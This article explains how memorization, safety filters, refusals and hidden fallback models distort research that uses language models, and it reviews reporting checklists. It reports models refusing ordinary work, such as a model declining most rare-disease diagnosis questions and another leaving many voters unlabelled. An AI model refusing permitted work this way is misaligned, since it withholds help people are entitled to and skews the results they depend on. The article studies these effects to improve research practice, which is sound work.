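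With figures like OpenAI's, a safety team can choose a threshold, estimate how many reviewers it needs and have a person check the kinds of image the classifier handles badly. Margaret Mitchell, who worked on both articles, asked for this breakdown by group when she and her colleagues first proposed model cards.

Some of the praise comes from people with a stake in the tool. ROOST was a launch partner and connected the classifier to Coop, and ROOST's founding president, Camille François, helped write both articles. Still, she and her colleagues had described what they wanted from such a card seven months before OpenAI published one, and they didn't play down the result for Black children.

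Publishing a classifier's weaknesses could help offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders look for weaknesses anyway, and that relying on secrecy does more harm than good. They prefer several layers of protection, so that one failure doesn't defeat the whole system. Their argument is strongest for error rates by race or age, which a safety team can use to see where children are going unprotected. More detailed information on evading a classifier would need more caution.

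Companies also have a selfish reason to stay silent about their failures, because readers can't compare the first company's figures with a competitor's. OpenAI is now in that position. Other companies' classifiers could be just as bad at detecting the abuse of Black children, or worse, but readers might conclude that OpenAI's is unusually bad. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to find the cause of the gap and show improvement, and other providers to investigate their own tools. They also want a better way to group the images, since American racial categories don't measure what people look like.

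OpenAI, ROOST and the researchers all want shared, independent tests. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted organization such as NCMEC keep a secure collection of verified images and run every company's classifier on it. Companies would get error rates by type of image and group of children without handling the images, and could publish the results in their model cards. Such a test could show whether OpenAI's classifier, which misses nearly two in five abusive images of Black children, is worse than others or typical of the industry.

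## How a study's results can depend on training data and filters

Researchers use language models to label social media posts, forecast economic figures and stand in for survey respondents. A fact that the model memorized in training, or an answer that a filter blocked, can therefore distort a published result. The case for reading a model's documentation before such a study rests on three premises:

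1. A study's results can depend on the model's training data and safeguards.
2. Developers' documents contain some facts about these that researchers can't easily discover by testing.
3. Those facts can change which model, sample or analysis a researcher chooses.

There is strong evidence that training data and safeguards affect results. How much the documents help varies a lot from one study to another.

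### Forecasting what the model already knows

A model can appear to predict an event that its training data already describe. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023, on economic history. Given little more than the name of a statistic and a date, the model recalled past unemployment rates to a tenth of a percentage point. For some dates, it also gave the exact level of the S&P 500 share index.

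They then asked it to forecast whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%, a threshold that splits past quarters roughly in half, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. A model that followed this instruction should have done worse on later quarters. GPT-4o was right 97.6% of the time before that date and 98.0% after it. On quarters after its real training cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time. The 40% is a rough figure because no more than about eight such quarters had passed when they finished the paper. But a forecaster who was right 98% of the time would almost never do that badly, even over five quarters.

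Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, found a similar problem when they tested GPT-4o on 10,000 bills from the US Congress. From a short description of each bill, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether it would pass 91.2% of the time for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. Always guessing "no" would have scored slightly higher, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% passed the Senate.

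A second test gave better evidence of memorization. Ludwig and colleagues showed GPT-4o the first half of each bill's description, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to disregard any information from after the bill was introduced, it still completed 330 exactly. With financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

Hiding names doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of companies' calls with investors, with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. The model still identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time. It also named the furniture company Ethan Allen and the correct quarter of 2018 from one page of generic talk about sales and shipping delays.

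Memorization can also affect tasks that don't look like forecasting. A reader in 2007 might have called an article about house prices optimistic, but a model trained on text about the 2008 crash may label it negative. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest asking whether a human analyst's answer would change if they knew what happened next. Hindsight wouldn't change which company names an analyst copies out of a report, but it could change which of the company's risks they judge important.

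### What testing can't settle

None of these findings came from a system card, and researchers can test a model themselves as well as read its documentation. They can ask the model to recall the figures they plan to use, and *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether a forecast's apparent success depends on memorization.

A recall test can prove that a model has memorized something but not that it hasn't, because another prompt may bring out what the first one missed. A deeper problem is that researchers want to know what the model would have predicted if its training had stopped before the event, but they can test only the model that was trained on the outcome. Its correct answers could come from skill or memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that its outputs can't reveal how well it would have forecast if it hadn't learned the outcome.

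Researchers can get around this by testing a model on events after its training cutoff, which it can't have memorized. Developers know the cutoff date and often publish it. *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (2025) focuses on predictions about the period after the models' cutoff to avoid memorization, even though this makes its sample smaller. One of its datasets still overlaps slightly with the period before the cutoff.

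The stated training cutoff may be wrong, however. Ludwig and colleagues cite research that questions the cutoffs given for closed models, and developers may keep training these models after release. Researchers can leave a margin of several months and check that the model's recall drops sharply after the stated date, as GPT-4o's did.

Researchers can also choose a design that relies less on the developer's claims. Ludwig and colleagues recommend using a downloadable model and testing it only on documents written after its weights were released, a date anyone can verify. Another option is to use documents that were never public, such as officials' case notes about defendants awaiting trial.

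No test can show whether a company will train its next model on the benchmark questions a researcher sends it. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers may have leaked 263 benchmarks to OpenAI by sending it their questions. Researchers can find out in advance whether a company will train on their data only from its policy. If the policy is unclear, a model that runs on their own computer is safer.

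### When refusals look like ignorance

A model's test score can understate its ability if it refuses some of the questions. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5 and three other models eight sets of questions. On MedQA, which resembles the American medical licensing exam, Fable 5 scored 79.7%, compared with 95.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions and got 96.6% of the rest right. On RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases, it refused 99.4% of the cases.

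Okonkwo and colleagues counted refusals separately, so they did not wrongly conclude that Anthropic's newer model knew less medicine. Their comparison is still not quite fair, because it scores Fable only on the questions it answered but scores the other models on all of them. This probably gave Fable little advantage on MedQA, because all three other models correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable refused or got wrong. On PubMedQA, which tests understanding of research abstracts, all three correctly answered only about a third of the questions that Fable refused or got wrong. Scoring every model on the same questions would show how much advantage Fable gained.

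The researchers had read that Fable passes flagged questions to Opus 4.8, yet all 1,945 refusals came back under Fable's name. They concluded that the refusals did not match Anthropic's documentation, and that they couldn't tell from outside whether its biology classifier was responsible.

Anthropic's help centre confirms that the API doesn't use the fallback by default. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* warns developers that a refusal arrives as a successful response, so a program that checks only for errors will miss it. Okonkwo and colleagues list the parts of each response that they saved, and the list doesn't include the category of the refusal, which might have answered their question.

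If the fallback had been on, and Opus 4.8 had answered the 222 refused questions as well as it answered the whole test, the combined system would have scored about 96%. This one setting may therefore have changed the score by more than 16 points.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains in the documentation for its testing tool, Inspect, that only a classifier's decision triggers a switch to a fallback. If the model itself declines because of its training, the refusal stands.

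System cards are often vague about training data, and readers can't learn from Fable's card which medical texts the model was trained on. But developers have to describe their API's behavior exactly, because customers' programs depend on it. Researchers should therefore read the technical pages as well as the card.

In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues list four reasons why a model may fail at a research task. The task may be too hard for any language model, it may be too hard only for the chosen model, post-training may have made the model refuse or distort its answers, or the researcher's prompt may be poor. They warn that the cause is often unclear from outside and that researchers shouldn't mistake a shallow problem for a deep one. The remedies differ, so a line of documentation that rules out one cause can save researchers a lot of work.

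### How a fallback can create a false difference

A fallback can also distort a comparison when the researcher gets an answer to every question. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model answers science questions better when they are phrased in everyday language. She sends it 5,000 questions in technical language and 5,000 equally hard ones in everyday language.

Suppose the wording makes no difference to either model's accuracy. The main model gets 90% of questions right and its fallback gets 75%. But technical terms trigger the filter more often, so the fallback answers 12% of the technical questions and 2% of the everyday ones.

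| | Technical language | Everyday language |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers from the main model | 88% × 90% = 79.2% | 98% × 90% = 88.2% |
| Right answers from the fallback | 12% × 75% = 9.0% | 2% × 75% = 1.5% |
| Measured accuracy | 88.2% | 89.7% |

The model seems to do 1.5 points better with everyday language, but the whole gap comes from the filter. It equals the difference in fallback rates (10 points) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the models (15 points). With 5,000 questions in each group, the gap would be statistically significant on a standard test, and a bigger study would make the mistake look more convincing without correcting it.

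People who use the product do get slightly worse answers to their technical questions, so the gap is real for them, but it would be wrong to report it as a finding about how the main model handles language. The researcher needs to decide whether she is studying the product or the main model.

She could have learned from a good card that the fallback existed, which subjects triggered it and which model took over. That would have been reason enough to record which model produced each answer, or to choose a model without such a filter. The figures of 12% and 2% could not have appeared in any card, because they depend on her questions. A low average, like Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions, might even have falsely reassured her.

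If she had a record of which model answered each question, she could compare only the main model's answers and find 90% in both groups. In a real study, leaving out the fallback model's answers could introduce a new bias, because the questions that trigger a filter may be harder than the rest. She could check by also sending all 10,000 questions directly to the fallback model. If wording made no difference there either, the filter would be the most likely explanation for the original gap.

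Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Permission Denied*, which tested how well coding agents work under security restrictions. Anthropic had reported in Fable 5's system card that the fallback was used in 20.9% of trials on Terminal-Bench, the same benchmark the study used. Like Anthropic, they recorded which model served each request. Opus 4.8 served at least one request in 27.6% of their 801 Fable trials, and every request in 12.9%. Without these records, they would have credited Fable with work that Opus 4.8 had done.

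Their rate was higher than Anthropic's, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's figure was wrong, because the researchers ran two thirds of their trials under restrictions that may have changed what the agents tried to do. The published figure was useful to them mainly as a warning of something they needed to measure themselves. Researchers can sensibly treat developers' statements in general this way, acting on a warning without trusting the number attached to it.

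Davidovich and colleagues also checked whether safety refusals became more common as the restrictions tightened, which could have made the restrictions look more harmful than they were. Refusals occurred with five of the twelve models, in 28 trials without restrictions, 41 with moderate restrictions and 29 with the strictest. Most of the increase under moderate restrictions came from one model, Claude Opus 5, often on tasks that the restrictions had made impossible anyway. The check covered only outright refusals, not Fable's fallbacks, so the fallback rate could still have differed between restriction levels.

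### How missing labels change what a study counts

Missing answers distort a study's results most when the model's refusals are related to what the study measures. Suppose a team wants to know how much of a forum's content is hateful. It gives a model 1,000 posts, of which 200 are hateful. The model refuses to label 40% of the hateful posts and 2% of the others, and labels the rest correctly.

| | Hateful | Not hateful | Total |
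|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Refused | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| Labelled | 120 | 784 | 904 |

Of the 904 labelled posts, 120 are hateful, so the team reports a share of about 13% instead of 20%. The team could still truthfully write that the model labelled more than 90% of the posts and made no mistakes.

The refusals also distort comparisons between forums. On a second forum where 10% of posts are hateful, the same refusal rates would give a measured share of 6.4%. The measured difference between the forums would then be about 7 points, when the real difference is 10.

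The 40% figure is invented, but the pattern is realistic. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models responded when asked to rewrite hateful text in harmless language. The texts they refused were generally more toxic than the average in the same collection, though there were exceptions. Models may refuse to label texts at a different rate than they refuse to rewrite them.

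The team could have learned from a card that the model tends to refuse hateful material, but not its refusal rates for this forum. The true share of hateful posts would be 12% if none of the 96 refused posts were hateful and 21.6% if all of them were. Even without a card, the team can correct the result completely by reading those 96 posts, which would reveal the other 80 hateful ones. A warning would mainly help the team plan, by setting aside time for reading or trying another model first.

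*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) measured the effect of missing labels on real data. Researchers who study inequality often have to guess people's race from their names. Pipal and colleagues tried this with 19,998 voters in North Carolina, one of the few states that record voters' self-reported race. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate tool, at 89.3%, but only on the half of the voters it labelled. It refused to label 21% of voters and gave no usable label for another 29%, mostly because it answered "Unknown". An older program, pyethnicity, did slightly better on the voters that both tools labelled.

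Haiku left three quarters of the Black voters unlabelled, but fewer than a fifth of the Hispanic voters. Its labels implied that 9.7% of the sample was Black, although the researchers had chosen a sample that was 25% Black. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels implied a gap of about 10 years.

Most of that error arose because Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately for older Black voters. Giving the remaining Black voters more weight wouldn't correct it, because they were younger than the missing ones. Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity almost eliminated the error in the age gap.

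Documentation would have been little help here, because nobody writing a card for Haiku could have predicted an age pattern among North Carolina voters. Small changes in the request also had large effects. When the researchers added each voter's county, which should have made guessing easier, the share of voters Haiku labelled fell from 54% to 31%. One version of the instructions led it to refuse 99% of names. For errors of this kind, testing the model is more useful than reading its documentation. Ludwig and colleagues recommend that researchers label a small sample by hand and use it to correct the model's results.

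Leaving refusals in the data can be as misleading as dropping them. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) ran refusals through automatic tools for measuring bias. The classifier toxic-bert flagged none of them, so a model that refused to discuss one group might look polite. Scoring with HurtLex, a list of offensive words, wrongly counted "I can't" as offensive, because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list. Deleting that entry removed most of the distortion.

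### Answers that training has softened

A model can also distort a study without refusing any requests. Some researchers ask models to play survey respondents, a method called silicon sampling. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work in which the simulated answers matched real ones fairly well on neutral subjects but less well on race, gender equality and identity. Post-training that makes a model less prejudiced may also make its answers less like those of real people, who hold prejudices.

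A developer may state in a card that it trained the model to avoid prejudiced answers. This would give researchers a reason to distrust a simulated survey about immigration more than one about breakfast cereal. The card wouldn't show how far the training had shifted the answer to any particular question, so researchers would need to compare the model's answers with those of real people. They could easily miss the problem, because the model still answers the affected questions and leaves no gaps in the data.

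### Does an open model avoid the problem?

Downloadable models avoid some of these difficulties. A company can't change or replace the downloaded model during a study, and the model can't have learned from anything published after its release. But it still has whatever behaviors it acquired in training. Open weights also don't guarantee open data, so researchers can't always search the training data for test questions as they can with OLMo.

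*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open models on labelling harmful content and found that they erred in opposite directions. Zephyr missed 32% of hate speech and wrongly flagged 24% of other posts, while Mistral missed only 5% but wrongly flagged 60%. On the invented forum, where 20% of posts are hateful, Zephyr would report about 33% as hateful and Mistral about 67%. The model that refused so many hateful posts would come closer to the true share, at 13%.

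A model with fewer safeguards doesn't necessarily give better measurements. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared how well models with strong safety training and "uncensored" models detect hate speech. The models with more safety training were right 69.0% of the time, and the uncensored ones 64.1%. The uncensored models were also more easily swayed when asked to adopt a political persona. The two groups may differ in other ways, so safety training may not be the cause, but these results don't support the idea that an unrestricted model is neutral.

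The best model for a study can depend on what the study measures. Pipal and colleagues also ran an open model, Qwen 2.5, on their own computer. It labelled nearly all the voters and overstated the age gap by only half a year, far less than Haiku. But Qwen did worse than Haiku on the gap in party registration. The share of voters registered as Democrats was actually 53 percentage points higher among Black voters than among White voters. Haiku's labels gave a gap of 34 points and Qwen's only about 19, because Qwen put more people in the wrong group.

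## What researchers are asked to record: the GUIDE-LLM checklist

Readers can judge whether a model's training data or filters affected a study only if the researchers recorded which model they used and how it responded. GUIDE-LLM is a checklist for recording these details in psychology, political science and other behavioural and social sciences. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues introduced it in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* on June 10, 2026. Its 14 core items thoroughly cover what researchers did with a model, but not what the developer has disclosed about it.

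### How 80 experts chose the items

A core team of ten researchers drafted 29 possible items. They then used the Delphi method, in which experts vote separately over several rounds and the organizers revise the proposals in between. In autumn 2025, 68 experts rated each item on a five-point scale. The core team dropped an unpopular item on environmental impact and merged or reworded others, leaving 22. In the second round, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each one, and 14 got the required majority of more than two thirds.

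| Group | What researchers report | Votes to include |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What they used the model for | 97.5% |
| | How closely people oversaw it | 73.8% |
| Model and system | Name, provider, size, exact version, access date and, if possible, a link | 100% |
| | Access route, and whether requests were separate or part of a chat | 85.0% |
| | Settings, such as temperature (how random the answers are) | 93.8% |
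| | Customization | 83.8% |
| | Any memory of earlier sessions | 78.8% |
| Prompts | Exact prompts | 98.8% |
| | System-wide instructions | 87.5% |
| Data and privacy | Handling of personal or sensitive data | 75.0% |
| Validation | Human checks of the model's output | 85.0% |
| | Any cleaning or reformatting of the output | 77.5% |
| Reproducibility | Whether they shared their code | 85.0% |
| Competing interests | Funding from AI companies and other ties to them | 72.5% |

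Only the item on the model's identity had unanimous support. The instructions tell researchers not to write just "ChatGPT" or "GPT-4", since each label covers several versions. How researchers accessed the model also matters, because a company's website and its API can behave differently.

Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses in the panel. Its members could become co-authors of the checklist they were voting on, 68 of the 80 were from North America or Europe, and nobody could abstain in the second round. These weaknesses cast little doubt on an item with 100% support, but they could have affected the close votes.

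### What the panel left out

Eight items did not get enough votes for inclusion in the second round. One covered training-data leakage, the panel's term for contamination, and 56.2% wanted to include it. Another, with 60% support, covered bias or other systematic differences in a model's behaviour that could affect the conclusions. An item on sharing conversation transcripts failed by one vote. All eight are now optional on GUIDE-LLM's website.

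Several experts said informally that they still considered the rejected items important but wanted a short list that would suit almost any study. That is a fair reason, since contamination hardly matters if a model only transcribes interviews. But researchers can also skip the item when a model answers a published psychology questionnaire, where contamination matters a great deal.

The first draft had an item on "safety layers/moderation systems", with provider filters as an example. About half of the experts who had an opinion wanted it, and 13% were indifferent, the highest share for any item. The core team merged it into "Customization", but the explanation no longer mentioned filters. The instructions for that item list changes such as further training, web search and added tools, as well as "provider-specific features that meaningfully shape system behavior", which could include a fallback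 model. But a researcher who used a model as the company supplied it would probably write "none". The instructions name content filters only under the optional item on ethics, as one way to protect people from harmful output.

The instructions also don't tell researchers to cite a system card. The closest match is another optional item, which covers why the researchers chose the model, including whether they know what data it was trained on and what follows if they don't. For downloadable models, the instructions require a link to a page such as the model's Hugging Face page, where developers usually post the model card. They don't require a similar link for closed models, whose users can find out the least on their own.

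Feuerriegel and colleagues regard their checklist as a complement to model cards, which describe a model but not how a particular study used it. If a study depends on a training cutoff or a filter, its readers need to know which model card the researchers relied on.

### Two completed checklists

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (October 2026) includes a checklist completed with unusual care. The researchers had ten models rate how they would feel about winning or losing money and then choose between gambles. They reached all ten through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

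OpenRouter offers no fixed versions, so the form identifies each model by the name in the request and the date of access. The form gives a size for only two of the ten models. The researchers requested a temperature of 0.5, but OpenAI's reasoning models accept only 1.0. OpenRouter doesn't report what temperature it applied to Kimi K2.5, one of the two main models in the study. It also doesn't report the numerical precision at which each model ran, which can affect the answers.

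One of the ten models was a base model, which has had no post-training. The researchers included it to see whether the patterns existed before that stage. It became unavailable before the main experiment in June, so they used its answers from February, when their prompts were slightly different. The difference between this model and the others could therefore come partly from the prompt wording. Readers can see this only because the form records the dates and the change in prompts.

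The form is less informative about refusals. The researchers reported that 33 ratings and 39 choices are missing because the responses contained no usable value, and that they did not keep those responses. Readers therefore can't tell whether the models refused or just answered in the wrong format. These few gaps would hardly matter among tens of thousands of ratings, but discarding such responses could hide a serious problem in a study of hate speech or weapons. The researchers wrote under "Customization" that there was none, and they did not mention filters there.

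The second form comes from *A Cracked Mirror* (November 2026), in which people chatted with models that presented themselves as more or less masculine or feminine. Its table of models is short enough to give almost in full:

| Model | Size | Identifier | Access dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not disclosed | gpt-5.5-2026-04-23 | October 12–16, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not disclosed | claude-sonnet-4-6 | October 12–16, 2026 |
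| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion parameters | mistral-medium-3-5 | October 12–16, 2026 |

Only the first identifier contains a date. The other two may also refer to fixed versions, but readers would have to check each company's policy. The table has no column for the training cutoff, the safeguards or the system card. If post-training had made one of the models reluctant to act out gender stereotypes, people's reactions to it would partly reflect that reluctance.

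Access dates can be useful even when the model version is uncertain. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict 340 Americans' answers to questions about vaccines. They warn that the model identifiers they used can later point to updated versions. They had run GPT-5.4-mini with their basic prompt in May and with the other prompts in August, so a change in the model could have looked like an effect of the prompt. To avoid this, they ran the basic prompt again in August and compared only the August results.

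Researchers can fill in the checklist without following its instructions. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) reproduces the warning against generic labels and, directly below it, gives the model as "gpt-4o", which covers at least three dated versions.

### Checklists for medicine and software engineering

Other fields have their own checklists, and some deal with training data more directly. TRIPOD-LLM, for medicine, is much longer than GUIDE-LLM, with 19 main items and 50 subitems. In one subitem, researchers report the dates of the oldest and newest text used to develop the model. Those using a commercial model can usually copy the newest date from the developer's stated cutoff, but they will rarely find the oldest.

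In practice, they may not try. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) tested whether models could check medical reviews against a reporting standard. The paper marked the subitem as not applicable because the study involved no additional training. But the subitem also covers the original training, whose data could have included the reviews. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* used TRIPOD-LLM to assess studies in kidney medicine and found that many left out details of the model and the prompts.

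Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, which they revised in June 2026. They cite a study that tried to reproduce published work and found that, of 18 papers that used OpenAI's models and shared their materials, only five provided enough to run, and none could be fully reproduced. One of their eight guidelines is to include an open model as a baseline, so that other researchers can later repeat at least that part of a study.

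*ELEVATE-GenAI* (2025), written for health economics, comes closest to covering what a system card should contain, but it accepts that researchers can't always identify the sources of a model's training data.

| Checklist | Training data | Model version |
|---|---|---|
| GUIDE-LLM | Optional item on leakage | Exact version and access date |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Dates of the oldest and newest text | Name, version and last date of training |
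| Baltes and colleagues | No separate guideline, though they name secrecy about training data as a problem | Version, configuration and customizations |
| *ELEVATE-GenAI* | Sources, where identifiable | Version, release date and access method |

### Why a link to the card isn't enough

A system card can change after a researcher has followed the best of these checklists and linked to it. Anthropic, for example, replaced the Fable 5 card's description of the hidden safeguard. A paper that quoted the original description and linked to the card would now send readers to a document that seems to contradict it. Researchers can avoid this by saving a dated copy of the card.

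Developers can also retire the model. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) measured how often this affects published research. They used a language model to extract the names of the models used in 74,029 papers on language processing since 2018. The extraction was about 95% accurate in a manual check of 100 papers. They then compared the names with the retirement dates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish.

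Of the 20,575 papers that used these companies' closed models, 71.6% used at least one that the company had retired or announced it would retire by June 2026. About a third (34.3%) used at least one that had already shut down. In 1,348 papers, all the closed models used from these companies had shut down, so nobody can repeat those experiments through an official service. Only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Dong and colleagues had to assign the rest to a model family or leave them out, so the individual dates are less certain than the overall pattern.

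Some models are available only for a short time. OpenAI shut down the preview of GPT-4.5 after four and a half months, and Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet after a year. As of July, OpenAI planned to shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. After that, researchers will still be able to read the GPT-5 system card, but not to test its claims on that version through OpenAI's API.

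Governments can make a model unavailable with much less warning. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on June 12, three days after launch, because of a US export control order, and restored it on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A team that had started collecting data at launch would have lost nearly three weeks.

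Anthropic also changed the filters when it restored the model and again in August, so tests of Fable 5 at launch, in July and in late August ran with three different sets of filters under the same name. Readers could not tell this from the exact model name, but they could work it out from the access dates and Anthropic's announcements.

Dong and colleagues compared GUIDE-LLM with the checklists of three groups of AI conferences. None of the four has an item on whether the company plans to retire the model, or on how others could check the results after it is retired. Dong and colleagues propose adding both items. To address the second, authors could publish the model's raw outputs, name an open model as a substitute and report its results, or admit that exact replication will be impossible.

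They warn that filters now block some scientific requests in biology and chemistry, but none of the 12 items on their own checklist covers filters, refusals or fallbacks. A study could satisfy all 12 without disclosing that another model had written a tenth of the answers.

### A sample record

The record below supplies these missing details for a fictional study of a fictional model, Finch 2. The researchers gave the model 600 school chemistry questions, each in English and in Welsh, to see whether it was equally accurate in both languages.

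| Entry | What the researchers write |
|---|---|
| Model | finch-2-2026-08-14 |
| Access | Developer's own API, October 5–7, 2026; separate requests; no system prompt; automatic fallback switched on |
| Retirement | No shutdown date announced as of October 7; all questions and answers are in the study's public archive |
| System card | Finch 2 System Card, version of September 20, 2026; saved copy in the archive |
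| Stated training cutoff | May 2026 |
| Stated filters | Training data: "harmful content" removed. In use: a chemistry classifier passes flagged requests to an older model, Finch 1 |
| Not disclosed | What counted as harmful; how much of the training data is in Welsh; whether it includes the exam questions; the classifier's error rate in either language |
| Test for contamination | Teachers wrote 100 of the questions in September. In both languages, accuracy on these was within one point of accuracy on the other 500 |
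| Refusals | English: 6 of 600. Welsh: 9 of 600 |
| Fallbacks | English: 12 of 600. Welsh: 48 of 600. Counted from the model name in each response |
| Accuracy on all questions, with refusals counted as wrong | English: 90.0%. Welsh: 84.0% |
| Accuracy on the 540 questions that Finch 2 itself answered in both languages | English: 91.3%. Welsh: 88.0% |

Without the entry on fallbacks, readers would think Finch 2 itself is six points worse in Welsh. The gap is 3.3 points when the researchers compare only Finch 2's own answers to the same questions. They report both figures, the six-point gap for the product and the 3.3-point gap for the model itself.

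The list of undisclosed facts shows the researchers what to test. They didn't know whether the exam questions were in the training data, so they added 100 new ones, though that is too few to rule out a small effect. They didn't know how well the classifier handled Welsh, so they counted fallbacks separately for each language. They couldn't test how much Welsh the model had learned from, so they can report that Finch 2 is weaker in Welsh but can't say whether a shortage of Welsh training text is the reason.

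Some researchers already record content filter settings. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), a study of how models respond to people seeking help, reports that the researchers accessed every model through Microsoft's Azure service with content filtering at its minimum. The disclosure, which takes only a few sentences, adds that products built on the same models may behave differently.

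### How much work this adds

Because checklists take time and authors can fill them in without much thought, the GUIDE-LLM panel repeatedly asked for a short form. Feuerriegel and colleagues cut the number of items by more than half, to 14. They defend the remaining items by pointing out that authors often leave out even the exact model version or the prompts.

Most of the sample record takes little effort to produce if researchers start early. A program can save the date, the model name and any refusal notice with each response. Saving a copy of the card takes a minute, and researchers can find the passages on training data and safeguards without reading all 300 pages. Reconstructing the same facts a year later may be impossible. GUIDE-LLM likewise recommends completing the form during the study, and it lets authors refer to sections of their paper instead of repeating them.

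The tests are the larger expense. Writing 100 new exam questions might take several teachers a few days. Extra requests to a model are often cheaper. Dong and colleagues give a made-up but realistic example in which 45,000 short requests cost $11.25, and all the data for the study of gains and losses cost about $70. Repeating a test of coding agents can cost far more, which would put small teams at a disadvantage if reviewers demanded it. Dong and colleagues want reviewers to treat their items as things to report, not as grounds for rejecting a paper.

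A sensible compromise would make some entries standard and leave the rest to judgement. Every study that relies on a model's answers could report the number of refusals and fallbacks and keep a dated copy of the card. A contamination test is worth the effort only when the model could have seen the material before and that exposure would change the result. A team that uses a model only to correct grammar needs none of this. Reviewers would also have to accept "the developer does not disclose this" as a complete answer, since authors can't report what a company keeps secret.
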